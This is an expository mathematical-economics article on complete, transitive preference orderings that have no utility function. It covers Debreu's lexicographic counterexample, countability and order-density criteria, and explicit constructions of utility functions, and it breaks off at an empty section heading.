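# Complete and transitive preferences that no utility function can represent

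## What a utility function is and what it has to do

A preference ordering ranks a set of options from worse to better, possibly with ties. A utility function represents that ranking by assigning a real number to every option, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for tied ones. An ordering that compares every pair of options without contradiction always has a utility function when the list of options is short, but on some very large sets it may not. The usual example ranks bundles of two goods by the amount of the first good, using the amount of the second only to break exact ties.

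The problem arises even in choice under certainty, where every option is a sure outcome. Rankings of lotteries need further conditions because the sizes of the utility numbers matter as well as their order.

### The ordering

*Consumer Theory* (Barten and Böhm, 1982), a survey chapter for mathematical economists, starts from the relation "at least as good as" and imposes three axioms on it. Every option is at least as good as itself (reflexivity). If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z (transitivity). For any options x and y, x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both (completeness). Reflexivity is redundant, since completeness covers the case where x and y are the same option. So a preference ordering is a complete and transitive "at least as good as" relation on a set of options.

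The relation "at least as good as" defines two others. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better than y. If each is at least as good as the other, the person is indifferent between them. Completeness guarantees that exactly one of these holds for any pair: x is strictly better, y is strictly better, or the person is indifferent.

Real choosers can violate these axioms. Barten and Böhm mention a household that decides by majority vote. Suppose its three members rank three holidays as A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the household's ranking is cyclic although each member's is transitive. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) gives a subtler case. Someone thinks $1000 is about the right sum for a project and likes other sums less the further they are from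 it. This person prefers $955 to $950 but has no sure preference between $1080 and either of them. If having no sure preference counts as indifference, this person's indifference is not transitive, because $950 and $955 each tie with $1080 but not with each other.

Neither chooser can have a utility function, because the relation "at least as large as" on the real numbers is complete and transitive, so any relation that numbers reproduce must be too. In Fishburn's case, the three sums would all need the same utility, but $955 would also need a higher utility than $950. The harder cases are orderings that are complete and transitive but still have no utility function.

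### The numbers

A utility function for an ordering is a real-valued function u on the options such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. An ordering that has a utility function is called representable. The condition must hold in both directions. If it required only that better options never get lower numbers, a function that assigns 7 to every option would satisfy it for any ordering.

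Take a lunch menu of five dishes. The diner likes curry best, then pie and omelette equally, then salad, then soup.

| Dish | Dishes no better than it | How many | Another utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | soup | 1 | −40 |
| Salad | soup, salad | 2 | 0 |
| Pie | soup, salad, pie, omelette | 4 | 0.5 |
| Omelette | soup, salad, pie, omelette | 4 | 0.5 |
| Curry | all five | 5 | 1000 |

Both columns of numbers are utility functions for this diner. The diner supplied only a ranking, so the sizes of the steps between numbers don't measure how much the diner cares. In the last column, the step from omelette to curry is 999.5 and the step from salad to pie is 0.5, but this doesn't mean the diner cares two thousand times as much about the first. An assignment of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 is not a utility function here, because it gives different numbers to pie and omelette, which the diner ranks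 equally.

Suppose u represents an ordering and f is strictly increasing, meaning that larger inputs always give larger outputs. Then f(u(x)) is at least f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) is at least u(y), so f(u(x)) is also a utility function for that ordering. Conversely, suppose u and v both represent the same ordering. Options with equal u are ranked equally and so have equal v, which means that v(x) depends only on u(x). In fact, v is a strictly increasing function of u on the values that u takes. A utility function for an ordering is therefore unique only up to a strictly increasing transformation, and economists call such a function ordinal.

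It follows that an ordering never lacks a utility function because the numbers would have to be too large. The function t/(1+|t|) is strictly increasing and maps the real line into the interval between −1 and 1, so any ordering that has a utility function has one with values in that interval. An ordering can still have a utility function when one option beats infinitely many others that keep getting better. For example, if the options are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, ranked upwards, and a prize better than all of them, then giving each n the value 1 − 1/n and the prize the value 1 represents the ordering.

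A consumer's demand can be defined without a utility function. Barten and Böhm define it directly from the ordering, as the affordable bundles that rank below no other affordable bundle. They treat the ordering as the more basic concept and the utility function as a convenient device. The function is still very useful, because it turns finding the best option into a maximisation problem, where the tools of calculus may apply.

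### The finite case

The count in the table works for every finite set. Let u(x) be the number of options no better than x, including x itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every option no better than y is also no better than x, so u(x) is at least u(y). If instead y is strictly better than x, then every option no better than x is also no better than y, and y is included in the count for y but not in the count for x, so u(y) is greater than u(x). By completeness, one of these cases holds for every pair, so u is a utility function. Fishburn leaves the finite case as an exercise.

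The result means that no finite record of choices from finite menus can show that a person's ordering has no utility function. However many such menus the person chooses from, some utility function on the dishes offered will agree with all of the choices. Having no utility function is a property of the ordering on the whole infinite set, and only a proof can establish it.

### Ties and chains

Ties complicate proofs, and a standard way to remove them is to group equally good options together. Indifference within a preference ordering is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it divides the options into non-overlapping groups, called indifference classes. When the options are bundles of two ordinary goods, these classes are the indifference curves in textbooks. The lunch menu has four classes, with pie and omelette sharing one and soup, salad and curry each in their own.

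One class ranks above another if some member of the first is strictly better than some member of the second. The choice of members makes no difference, because if x is strictly better than y, x′ ties with x, and y′ ties with y, then x′ is strictly better than y′. Fishburn proves that the resulting order is a chain, meaning that no two different classes tie.

A utility function gives every option in an indifference class the same number, so it also defines a function on the classes. Conversely, a function on the classes gives each option the number of its class. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) describes a utility function as an embedding of the chain of indifference classes in the real line, that is, a copy of the chain made of real numbers in the same order. An ordering is representable exactly when such an embedding exists.

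The chain can therefore be much smaller than the set of options. If we rank the points of the plane by their first coordinate, rounded down to a whole number, the chain is just the whole numbers in their usual order, and the rounded coordinate is itself a utility function. The chain can also be as large as the original set. In the two-good example with exact tie-breaking, no two different bundles tie, so each bundle is its own class.

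### Countable and uncountable sets

Setting an option's utility to the number of options that are no better than it fails when that number is infinite. If fractions are ranked by size, for example, every fraction has infinitely many below it. The next step depends on whether the chain is countably or uncountably infinite.

A set is countable if its members can be put in a finite or endless list where each has a definite position. The whole numbers are countable. So are the rational numbers (zero and all positive and negative fractions), even though infinitely many others lie between any two of them, because the list need not be in order of size. Fishburn suggests arranging the positive ones in a square array, with 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the first row and 2/1, 2/2, 2/3 and so on in the second. Reading row by row would never get past the first row, but reading along the diagonals reaches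 every fraction: 1/1, then 1/2 and 2/1, then 1/3, 2/2 and 3/1, and so on. The list is complete once repetitions such as 2/2 are removed, zero is placed at the start, and each negative is inserted directly after its positive.

The real numbers, which correspond to all the points on a continuous line, are uncountable, meaning that no list contains them all. Given any list of endless sequences of 0s and 1s, we can write a new sequence whose first term differs from the first term of the first sequence, whose second term differs from the second term of the second, and so on. The new sequence differs from every listed one somewhere, so the list was incomplete. We can read each sequence as a decimal, such as 0.0110... Different sequences give different real numbers, since two different decimals are equal only when one of them ends in endless 9s. The real numbers therefore include a collection too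 large to list, so they can't be listed either.

If there are countably many indifference classes, a utility function always exists. Fishburn proves this by listing the classes and giving each in turn a number above, below or between those already used, according to its rank. A suitable number is always available because a rational number lies between any two different real numbers. If there are uncountably many classes, a utility function may not exist, but sometimes it does. For example, u(x) = x represents the real numbers ordered by size.

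Although the real line has uncountably many points, it can hold only countably many non-overlapping intervals of positive length. Each such interval contains a rational number, no two contain the same one, and the rationals are countable. An ordering therefore has no utility function if representing it would require uncountably many of these intervals. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives the exact condition, which is that an ordering has a utility function if and only if it has a suitable countable subset. Any ordering of a countable set meets this condition.

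### How existence became something to prove

Economists were late to ask whether every preference ordering has a utility function because they had the function before they had the ordering. According to Moscati's *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (2005), William Stanley Jevons was already writing utility as a function of the quantity consumed in 1871, although he granted that nobody could measure it. The next two generations tried to remove the need for measurement. Barten and Böhm credit Vilfredo Pareto, in 1896, with what seems to be the first recognition that any increasing transformation of a utility function leaves the consumer's behaviour unchanged. By 1939, when John Hicks published *Value and Capital*, the theory of demand could do without measurable utility, but it still began with a utility function, now an ordinal one.

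Economists could ask whether a utility function represents a preference ordering only once they took the ordering as the starting point. Ragnar Frisch gave preferences an axiomatic treatment in 1926, and in papers of 1943–44 Herman Wold derived a continuous utility function from conditions on preferences. Barten and Böhm call Wold's work the first rigorous study of the representation problem, though Moscati says his analysis was not completely correct. The mathematician Samuel Eilenberg had published a relevant result in 1941, which Barten and Böhm count among the contributions that eventually solved the problem.

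In 1954, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen presented what economists came to call the paradox of lexicographic preferences, and Gérard Debreu proved that certain conditions are sufficient for a continuous utility function to exist. Debreu's paper appeared in the volume *Decision Processes*. Suppes (1955) reviewed the volume, noting the sufficient conditions and mentioning, in parentheses, an ordering of the plane that no numerical function represents.

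Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks were still confused about the older assumption, decades after mathematicians had disproved it. He singled out Fama and Miller, who had asserted that comparability and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist when the options are lists of n real numbers. Varma called this "totally false" and pointed out that it fails even for a single good, where each option is one real number. He did not claim the results as new. He blamed the confusion on the difficult mathematics of the original papers and their distance from the finance literature.

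Before writing u(x) for a complete and transitive ordering on a large set, one has to check whether a utility function can represent the ordering. If one can, the next step is to construct it, and some applications also need it to be continuous. *Continuous Preference Orderings Representable by Utility Functions* (Hervés-Beloso and Cruces, 2019) surveys the literature on this problem. If the ordering fails the test, the next step is to prove that no utility function exists, since failing to find a formula doesn't prove this. It is then useful to find the cause of the failure, because it determines which substitute for a utility function will work.

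## Proving that the lexicographic ordering has no utility function

The lexicographic ordering ranks pairs of real numbers the way a dictionary orders words. A pair (x₁, x₂) is better than (y₁, y₂) if x₁ > y₁, or if x₁ = y₁ and x₂ > y₂. So (3, 0) is better than (2, 1000), and (2, 1000) is better than (2, 999). If the first number stands for litres of wine and the second for loaves of bread, someone with these preferences would give up any amount of bread for one more drop of wine, but would still prefer more bread when the amount of wine is the same.

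The lexicographic ordering is complete and transitive. It is complete because the first numbers decide between any two different pairs unless they are equal, in which case the second numbers decide. For transitivity, suppose p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r. Then the first number of p is at least as large as that of r. If it is larger, p is better than r. If the two are equal, q has the same first number as well, so the second numbers decide every comparison. The second number of p is then at least as large as that of q, which is at least as large as that of r, so p is at least as good as r.

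Weighted sums, the obvious candidates, fail to represent the lexicographic ordering. The sum 1000x₁ + x₂ gives (0, 1) the value 1 and (0.0005, 0) the value 0.5, although the second pair is better. A larger weight M fails in the same way for a smaller amount of wine, because (0, 1) still gets 1 and (1/(2M), 0) gets only 1/2. Gérard Debreu's 1954 counterexample rules out every possible formula.

### The proof

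Suppose that some function u represents the ordering. For each real number x, the pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 0) < u(x, 1). Choose a rational number r(x) strictly between these two values. (To make the choice definite, fix a list of the rationals and take the first one that fits.)

Now take any y greater than x. The pair (y, 0) is better than (x, 1), because its first number is larger. Therefore

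r(x) < u(x, 1) < u(y, 0) < r(y).

The rational number r(x) strictly increases with x, so different real numbers get different rationals. Since the rationals can be listed, the real numbers could be listed too, which is impossible. Therefore, the utility function u does not exist.

A utility function would have to give each of the uncountably many vertical lines in the plane its own interval of numbers, disjoint from the others, but the real line contains only countably many such intervals. The proof uses only two points on each vertical line, those whose second number is 0 or 1. *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture proofs by Dean, uses 1 and 2 instead, and the argument is the same.

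### Why a discontinuous function does not help

Debreu's proof does not assume that u is continuous, so it also rules out discontinuous utility functions. A shorter argument rules out only continuous ones. The pair (1/n, 0) is better than (0, 1) for every positive integer n, and these pairs approach (0, 0) as n grows. A continuous u would therefore make u(0, 0) at least as large as u(0, 1), although (0, 0) is the worse pair.

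Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, writes that lexicographic preferences on the plane have no continuous real-valued representation, and that "every representing function must exhibit a jump discontinuity along vertical lines". The first statement is true but too weak, because no real-valued representation exists, continuous or not. The second is therefore true only vacuously, and it wrongly suggests that discontinuous representations exist.

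Allowing u to jump does not help, because it would need too many jumps. Let h(x) = u(x, 0). For every y > x, h(y) > u(x, 1), so h must jump up by at least u(x, 1) − u(x, 0) at every real x. But an increasing function can jump at only countably many points, since its jumps skip over non-overlapping intervals. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) base their non-existence proof on this fact in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*. They find a point where u(x, 0) and u(x, 1) are both continuous in x, and show that the two values would have to be equal there.

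Aryal's mistake seems to come from counting a function as an admissible utility if it never gives a better option a lower number. Under this condition, Aryal arrives at multiples of x₁ as the "lexicographic utility", but these functions give (0, 0) and (0, 1) the same number, so they don't represent the ordering. Aryal also admits weighted sums of x₁ and x₂ with two positive weights, which fail even this condition, as the example with 1000x₁ + x₂ showed. The paper's introduction contains a related error. Aryal cites Szpilrajn's theorem that every partial order extends to a total order, and infers that every incomplete preference has a utility function. The inference fails because some total orders, including the lexicographic ordering, have no utility function.

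Conversely, an ordering can have a utility function without having a continuous one. An example is the earlier ranking of the plane by the first coordinate rounded down, because any utility function for it must jump where that coordinate reaches a whole number.

### Changing the domain

Whether a lexicographic ordering has a utility function depends on which numbers can appear in each position. Suppose the first number must be an integer and the second must be at least 0 and less than 1. Then u(x, y) = x + y is a utility function. Every real number is an integer plus a fraction of this kind in exactly one way, so the pairs are ordered in the same way as the real numbers. If the second number can also equal 1, this formula gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same value, but x + y/2 works.

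A lexicographic ordering can have a utility function even when the second number ranges over all the reals, if the first is a whole number. Zheng's *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences* gives x + arctan(y)/π, where x is the first number and y the second. The arctangent term squeezes the real line into an interval of length one, the distance between neighbouring whole numbers.

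This method does not carry over directly to rationals first and reals second, because a rational has no nearest neighbour. We have to create the gaps. List the rationals as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and reserve an interval of length 2⁻ᵏ for qₖ. These lengths add up to 1. Start the interval for qₖ at the total length of the intervals for all smaller rationals, and place the pairs (qₖ, y) inside it in order of y:

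u(qₖ, y) = (the sum of 2⁻ʲ over all j with qⱼ < qₖ) + 2⁻ᵏ s(y).

Here s(y) = eʸ/(1 + eʸ), which increases with y and stays strictly between 0 and 1. The list from the previous section begins 0, 1, −1, 1/2, −1/2, so zero gets an interval of length 1/2. The negative rationals together take up 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + ... = 1/6, so the interval for zero runs from 1/6 to 2/3.

Shi and colleagues give a construction of this kind. The sum has to run over the rationals smaller than qₖ, wherever they appear in the list. Zheng's formula for the rationals between 0 and 1 instead adds the weights of those that come earlier in the list, so it ranks the rationals by their place in the list and does not represent the lexicographic ordering.

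The lexicographic ordering still has no utility function when the first coordinate can be any real number but the second can only be 0 or 1, because Debreu's proof uses only these pairs. *Representable Lexicographic Products* (Giarlotta, 2004) attributes the failure to jumps in the ordering, which are pairs of options with nothing ranked strictly between them. This ordering has uncountably many jumps, because (x, 0) and (x, 1) form one for every real x.

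The lexicographic ordering also has no utility function when the first coordinate is real and the second is rational. This domain contains the previous one, and a utility function on the larger domain would still work on the smaller. Shi and colleagues use this case as a warning about combining utility functions. For any fixed rational q, the pairs (x, q) have the utility function x. The whole domain is a union of countably many such rows, but the full ordering has no utility function. If the rational coordinate is compared first instead, the ordering is representable.

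### The rule for two sets of numbers

One rule covers all of these cases. Let A and B be sets of real numbers, where B has at least two elements. The lexicographic ordering of the pairs (a, b), with a from A and b from B, has a utility function exactly when A is countable.

Suppose first that u represents the ordering. Take two elements b < b′ of B. For each a in A, choose a rational between u(a, b) and u(a, b′). As in Debreu's proof, these rationals strictly increase with a, so different elements of A get different rationals. Since the rationals are countable, so is A.

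Now suppose that A is countable, and list its elements as a₁, a₂ and so on. Let S(k) be the sum of 2⁻ʲ over all j with aⱼ < aₖ, and define u(aₖ, b) = S(k) + 2⁻ᵏ s(b), with s as before. If two pairs have the same first element, the one with the larger b gets the higher value because s is increasing. If aᵢ < aₖ, then S(k) includes everything in S(i) and also 2⁻ⁱ, so for any b and b′ in B

u(aᵢ, b) < S(i) + 2⁻ⁱ ≤ S(k) < u(aₖ, b′).

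So u ranks every two pairs correctly, whatever the size of B.

B must have at least two elements because, if it had only one, there would be no ties to break and a itself would be a utility function for any A. By the same rule, the ordering can lack a utility function even if A contains no interval. For example, the set of decimals made up only of 0s and 1s contains no interval but is uncountable, so if A is this set and B has two elements, the ordering has no utility function.

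The number of levels the person distinguishes on the first criterion has to be countable. Shi and colleagues point out that rounding can reduce an uncountable set of amounts to a countable set of levels. If our wine drinker compares wine only by whole litres and then looks at the bread, the ordering has the utility function ⌊x₁⌋ + s(x₂), where ⌊x₁⌋ is the amount of wine rounded down.

Shi and colleagues also extend the rule to longer lists of criteria, each with at least two levels and each representable on its own. With finitely many criteria, the ordering is representable exactly when every criterion except the last has countably many levels. An endless sequence has no last criterion, so all the criteria must have countably many levels. Giarlotta's classification, published earlier, also covers lists that continue after an endless sequence. For example, the ordering given by an endless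 sequence of yes-or-no criteria is representable, but adding one more yes-or-no tie-break after the whole sequence makes it unrepresentable. This is because the sequences of answers take the place of A, and there are uncountably many of them.

### Criteria that combine both goods

The two criteria need not be the amounts of the two goods. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, describes a car buyer who first compares cars by their mix of safety and mileage, and chooses the higher mileage when two mixes are equally good. In general, a function f of both amounts determines the ranking, and another function g breaks ties.

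Banerjee gives two conditions that together rule out a utility function. The first is that f takes different values at different points on the diagonal, where the two amounts are equal. The second is that, for uncountably many numbers r, some bundle off the diagonal has the same value of f as (r, r) but a different value of g. A utility function would then have to give each such r its own interval of utility numbers, so Debreu's argument applies.

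In one of Banerjee's examples, a person wants the largest total x₁ + x₂ and, among equal totals, the largest x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which favours an even split. The bundles (r, r) and (r − ε, r + ε) both total 2r, but the second criterion gives r/2 for the first and (r² − ε²)/(2r), a smaller value, for the other. So the ordering has no utility function, even though each criterion could be a utility function on its own.

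Banerjee also shows that a utility function can exist when either condition fails. If f is constant, the ordering depends only on g, so g is a utility function. If g depends only on f, any two options with the same value of f also have the same value of g, so f is a utility function.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose someone prefers bundles with a larger difference |x₁ − x₂| and breaks ties by the total. The first condition fails because the difference is zero along the diagonal. But for every t ≥ 0, the bundles (t, 0) and (t + 1, 1) have the same difference and different totals, so this ordering has no utility function either.

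We can replace the two conditions with an exact one. Call a value of f split if at least two options have that value but differ in g. The ordering is representable exactly when only countably many values are split. If uncountably many values are split, choosing a rational for each gives the usual contradiction. If countably many are split, list them as t₁, t₂ and so on. Let u(x) be f(x) plus the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all k with tₖ < f(x), and add 2⁻ᵏ s(g(x)) if f(x) = tₖ. This opens a gap at each split value wide enough for the utilities of the options that share it. In the rule for A and B, every element of A is split if B has at least two elements.

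### Does anyone have such preferences?

A natural objection is that the example has nothing to do with real choosers, since hardly anyone would trade all their bread for a drop of wine. Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, reports a more theoretical objection, that a reasonable person's preferences cannot be lexicographic because reasonable preferences should have a utility function. But the example calls into question whether reasonable preferences should have one, so the objection can't simply assume it.

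Knoblauch replies that the objection does not apply to groups. Suppose each executive in a team has a utility function. The top executive chooses between two options unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes the choice to her deputy, and so on. The team's ranking is lexicographic and may have no utility function. With two executives, it has none if uncountably many of the top executive's utility levels each contain two options that her deputy does not rank equally.

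A preference need not be extreme to lack a utility function. Suppose someone wants a room as close as possible to 20 degrees and, of two temperatures equally far from 20, prefers the warmer. For every distance d greater than zero, 20 − d and 20 + d are equally far from 20, so the person prefers 20 + d. This tie-break applies at uncountably many distances, so no utility function exists. The options here are single real numbers, which illustrates Varma's point that the problem can arise with only one good.

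Shi and colleagues cite 2007 work by Yee and co-authors in which about two-thirds of the subjects used lexicographic rules to evaluate smartphones. Zheng gives the example of Chinese college applications, where students rank universities first and then majors. But these choices involve finitely many options, so a utility function exists. The same is true of the room if a thermometer shows only tenths of a degree and the person goes by the reading.

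The counterexample does not depend on such evidence. Giarlotta says that Debreu used it to disprove economists' "inveterate belief" that every preference relation has a utility function. One complete and transitive ordering without a utility function disproves that belief, even if nobody has that ordering. Banerjee notes that the lexicographic ordering is also monotone, meaning that more of either good is better when the other stays the same, so adding monotonicity would not make the belief true. Adding continuity would make it true on the plane, and the lexicographic ordering is not continuous, as the pairs (1/n, 0) showed.

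## Testing an ordering and building its utility function

The rule for two sets of numbers covers only lexicographic orderings. Another test applies to every preference ordering, and the proof that it works gives a formula for the utility function.

Write x ≺ y if y is strictly better than x, x ~ y if the two tie, and x ≼ y if y is at least as good as x. A set D of options is order-dense if, whenever x ≺ y, some d in D satisfies x ≼ d ≼ y. This d may lie strictly between x and y, tie with one of them, or be one of them. A preference ordering has a utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense set.

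The rationals are such a set for the real numbers ranked by size. For the whole numbers, D can be the entire set. No whole number lies strictly between 3 and 4, but d can be 3 itself.

Applying the criterion is often quicker than searching for a formula. Take the lexicographic ordering of pairs whose first number is rational and whose second is real. Constructing its utility function required reserving an interval for each rational, but we can show that a utility function exists just by letting D be the pairs in which both numbers are rational. If two pairs differ in their first numbers, another rational lies between those numbers, and any pair in D that starts with it lies between the two pairs. If the first numbers are equal, a rational lies between the second numbers, and combining it with the shared first number gives a pair in D between the two. D is countable because we can list pairs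 of rationals along diagonals, as with the fractions.

The same D fails if the first number can be any real. Every pair between (√2, 0) and (√2, 1) starts with √2, so none is in D. Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, mention that bundles with rational coordinates often serve as D under suitable continuity assumptions. Without such assumptions, D can have members arbitrarily close to every point of the plane and still have none between two given pairs in the ordering.

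The ordering by an endless sequence of yes-or-no criteria also passes the test. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the options are endless sequences of 0s and 1s, and the better of two sequences is the one with a 1 at the first position where they differ. Let D be the set of sequences with only finitely many 1s. D is countable, because only finitely many of these sequences have their last 1 at any given position. If x ≺ y, then x has 0 and y has 1 at the first position where they differ. Copying y up to and including that position and continuing with 0s gives a sequence in D that is better than x and at most as good as y.

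### From an order-dense set to a utility function

Voorneveld and Weibull start from the idea that a better option has a larger set of worse options, so a suitable measure of that set's size is a utility function. If the set is finite, we can count its members. If it is infinite, we can give each member of D a positive weight, with a finite total, and add up the weights of those that are in the set.

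List D as d₁, d₂ and so on, and give dₙ the weight 2⁻ⁿ. The weights add up to at most 1. Now define

u(x) = (the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with dₙ ≺ x) + (the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with dₙ ≼ x).

A member of D that is worse than x counts twice, a member that ties with x counts once, and a better member does not count.

To check that u represents the ordering, suppose first that x ~ y. Then every member of D compares with x as it does with y, so u(x) = u(y). Next suppose that x ≺ y. Every member of D that counts in a sum for x also counts in the same sum for y, so neither sum is smaller for y. Because D is order-dense, it has a member d with x ≼ d ≼ y. If d ≺ y, then d counts in the strict sum for y but not in the strict sum for x. If d ~ y, then x ≺ d, so d counts in the weak sum for y but not in the weak sum for x. In both cases u(x) < u(y).

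For example, suppose there are four options, ranked a ≺ b ≺ c ≺ d, and D contains all of them, listed in the order c, a, d, b.

| Option | Weight | Sum over strictly worse options | Sum over options at most as good | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.8125 | 1.125 |
| d | 0.125 | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 1.75 |

The list does not follow the ranking, and c has the largest weight although d is the best option. The values still come out in the right order because the value of a better option includes every weight counted for a worse one, plus at least one more. A different list would give different numbers but the same ranking.

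Either sum alone would have been enough in this table, but we need both when D leaves some options out. For example, the set {b, c} is order-dense for the four options, because b separates a from b and b from c, while c separates c from d. The sums below use weights of 0.5 for b and 0.25 for c.

| Option | Sum over strictly worse members of D | Sum over members of D at most as good | u |
|---|---|---|---|
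| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| d | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The strict sum alone gives a and b the same number, and the weak sum alone gives c and d the same number. Adding the two sums gives all four different numbers.

D has to be countable because uncountably many positive weights cannot have a finite total. Each positive weight is larger than 1/k for some whole number k. If only finitely many weights were larger than 1/k for each k, we could list all the weights by going through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Uncountably many weights cannot be listed, so for some k infinitely many of them are larger than 1/k, and these alone have an infinite sum.

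The formula does not always give a continuous function. If we apply it to the real numbers ranked by size, with the rationals as D, u jumps at every rational, although v(x) = x is a continuous utility function for the same ordering.

### Placing the members of D one at a time

*A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (Ouwehand, 2010) takes another construction from the textbooks, which works on the chain of indifference classes. The construction gives the first member of D the number 1/2. Each later member gets the midpoint between its nearest neighbours among those already placed. If it is the worst so far, it gets the midpoint between 0 and its only neighbour, and if it is the best so far, it gets the midpoint between its only neighbour and 1. For example, suppose the options a, b, c, d run from worst to best and are listed in the order c, a, d, b. Then c gets 0.5, a gets 0.25, d gets 0.75,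 and b gets 0.375, the midpoint between a and c.

Each option x outside D then gets the least upper bound of the numbers assigned to members of D that are at most as good as x, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds. This step fails for some order-dense sets. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, ranked by size. No option lies strictly between 1 and 2, so D must contain at least one of them. If D contains 1 but not 2, the best member of D at or below 2 is 1, so 1 and 2 get the same number even though 2 ranks higher.

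Adding both options to D whenever nothing lies strictly between them fixes this problem. Ouwehand's proof has the problem because it adds only the lower option, but his closing remarks describe D as containing both, and the proof works with that correction. *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* (Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet, 2006) adds both, along with the best and worst options if they exist. The formula with two sums does not need these additions.

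### Countably many indifference classes

The criterion implies the earlier result that an ordering with countably many indifference classes has a utility function. Let D contain one option from each class. Whenever x ≺ y, the option in D from y's class is better than x and ties with y, so D is order-dense.

The strict sum is enough here. If x ≺ y, the option taken from x's class is worse than y but not worse than x, so the sum is larger for y. Aleskerov and colleagues prove the countable case this way. For the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, listed in their usual order, the strict sum gives 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on.

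The result holds however the classes are arranged. For example, a lexicographic ordering of lists of ten rational numbers has a utility function because there are only countably many such lists.

Dean proves the countable case by placing the options one after another, as Fishburn does, and then asks students why the proof does not extend to uncountable sets. The proof requires every option to receive a number at some finite step. Any list of options from an uncountable set leaves some out, and the omitted options never receive a number.

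### From a utility function to an order-dense set

To prove the other half of the criterion, suppose that u represents an ordering. We have to find a countable order-dense set. The difficulty is jumps, which are pairs with nothing strictly between them, like 1 and 2 in the example above.

When there are ties, many pairs of points can form the same jump. If we rank points in the plane by their first coordinate rounded down, every point whose rounded coordinate is 0 forms a jump with every point whose rounded coordinate is 1. There are uncountably many such pairs, although the ordering has a utility function. We therefore count jumps in the chain, where all these pairs are a single jump between two indifference classes.

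Counted in this way, a representable ordering has at most countably many jumps. For each jump, choose a rational number strictly between the utilities of its lower and upper options. Consider two different jumps, x ≺ y and x′ ≺ y′. They can't have the same lower class, because then the worse of y and y′ would lie strictly inside the other jump. So we may suppose that x ≺ x′. Since x′ does not lie strictly between x and y, it is at least as good as y, and therefore

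u(x) < u(y) ≤ u(x′) < u(y′).

The rational chosen for the first jump is below u(y), and the one chosen for the second is above u(x′), so they are different. The rationals are countable, so there are only countably many jumps.

To construct D, we take each pair of rationals r < r′ and, if some option has a utility strictly between them, put one such option into D. There are countably many pairs of rationals, so this adds countably many options. For every jump, we then add one option from its lower class and one from its upper class. D is still countable. Aleskerov and colleagues note that picking the options uses the axiom of choice, the principle that we can pick one member from each of infinitely many non-empty sets at once.

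To see that D is order-dense, suppose that x ≺ y. If this pair is a jump, D contains an option that ties with y. If not, some z lies strictly between x and y, and we can find rationals with

u(x) < r < u(z) < r′ < u(y).

The option picked for r and r′ has a utility between them, so it lies strictly between x and y. This completes the proof of the criterion.

We have to add the endpoints of each jump separately because the options we pick using pairs of rationals may not include them. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, every interval between two rationals around 1 also contains options just below 1, and every such interval around 2 also contains options just above 2. We might pick those every time and never pick 1 or 2.

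If an ordering has a utility function, so does its restriction to any subset of the options, because we can restrict the function to that subset. The subset therefore also meets the criterion, but it may need a different D. For example, the rationals are order-dense in the real numbers, but none of them belongs to the set of irrational numbers. We can use the construction above to find a new D within the subset.

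### How to prove that there is no utility function

A proof that no utility function exists must rule out every candidate for D, since one might work even if another fails. Either of two patterns rules them all out, even if it appears in only part of the ordering.

One pattern is uncountably many jumps, again counted in the chain. The earlier preference for a room close to 20 degrees has this pattern, because 20 − t and 20 + t form a jump for every distance t greater than zero.

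Many unrepresentable orderings have no jumps. In the lexicographic plane, for example, another point always lies between any two points on the same vertical line. The more general pattern is an uncountable collection of non-overlapping intervals, each containing two options that do not tie. An interval here is a set of options that contains everything ranked between any two of its members and everything that ties with a member. Of two non-overlapping intervals, one must lie wholly below the other, because otherwise a member of one would lie between two members of the other and so belong to both.

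Debreu's argument then applies. If u were a utility function, we could choose two options x ≺ y in each interval and a rational number between u(x) and u(y). Each interval would have a different rational, which is impossible because there are uncountably many intervals and only countably many rationals. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2021) uses this argument for the lexicographic ordering of a square, where the vertical lines are the intervals.

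We can often skip the intervals and look for pairs of options labelled by real numbers. Suppose that for each t in an uncountable set of reals there are options xₜ ≺ yₜ, and that yₜ ≼ xₛ whenever t < s. Then no utility function exists. The pairs may share options, because if there were a utility function u, the numbers strictly between u(xₜ) and u(yₜ) would still not overlap with those for any other t.

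Both conditions on the intervals are necessary. The real numbers ranked by size contain uncountably many intervals with two different members, such as those from t to t + 1, but these overlap. They also contain uncountably many non-overlapping intervals of one point each, but none of these has two members that differ in rank.

Uncountably many indifference classes rule out a utility function if they outnumber the real numbers, because a utility function must give each class a different number. Aleskerov and colleagues give the example of any ordering without ties on the collection of all sets of real numbers. This collection is larger than the set of real numbers, so no such ordering has a utility function.

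Failing to find these patterns doesn't prove that a utility function exists. To prove it, we need a countable order-dense set, the function itself, or a theorem that guarantees one of them.

### Different versions of the condition

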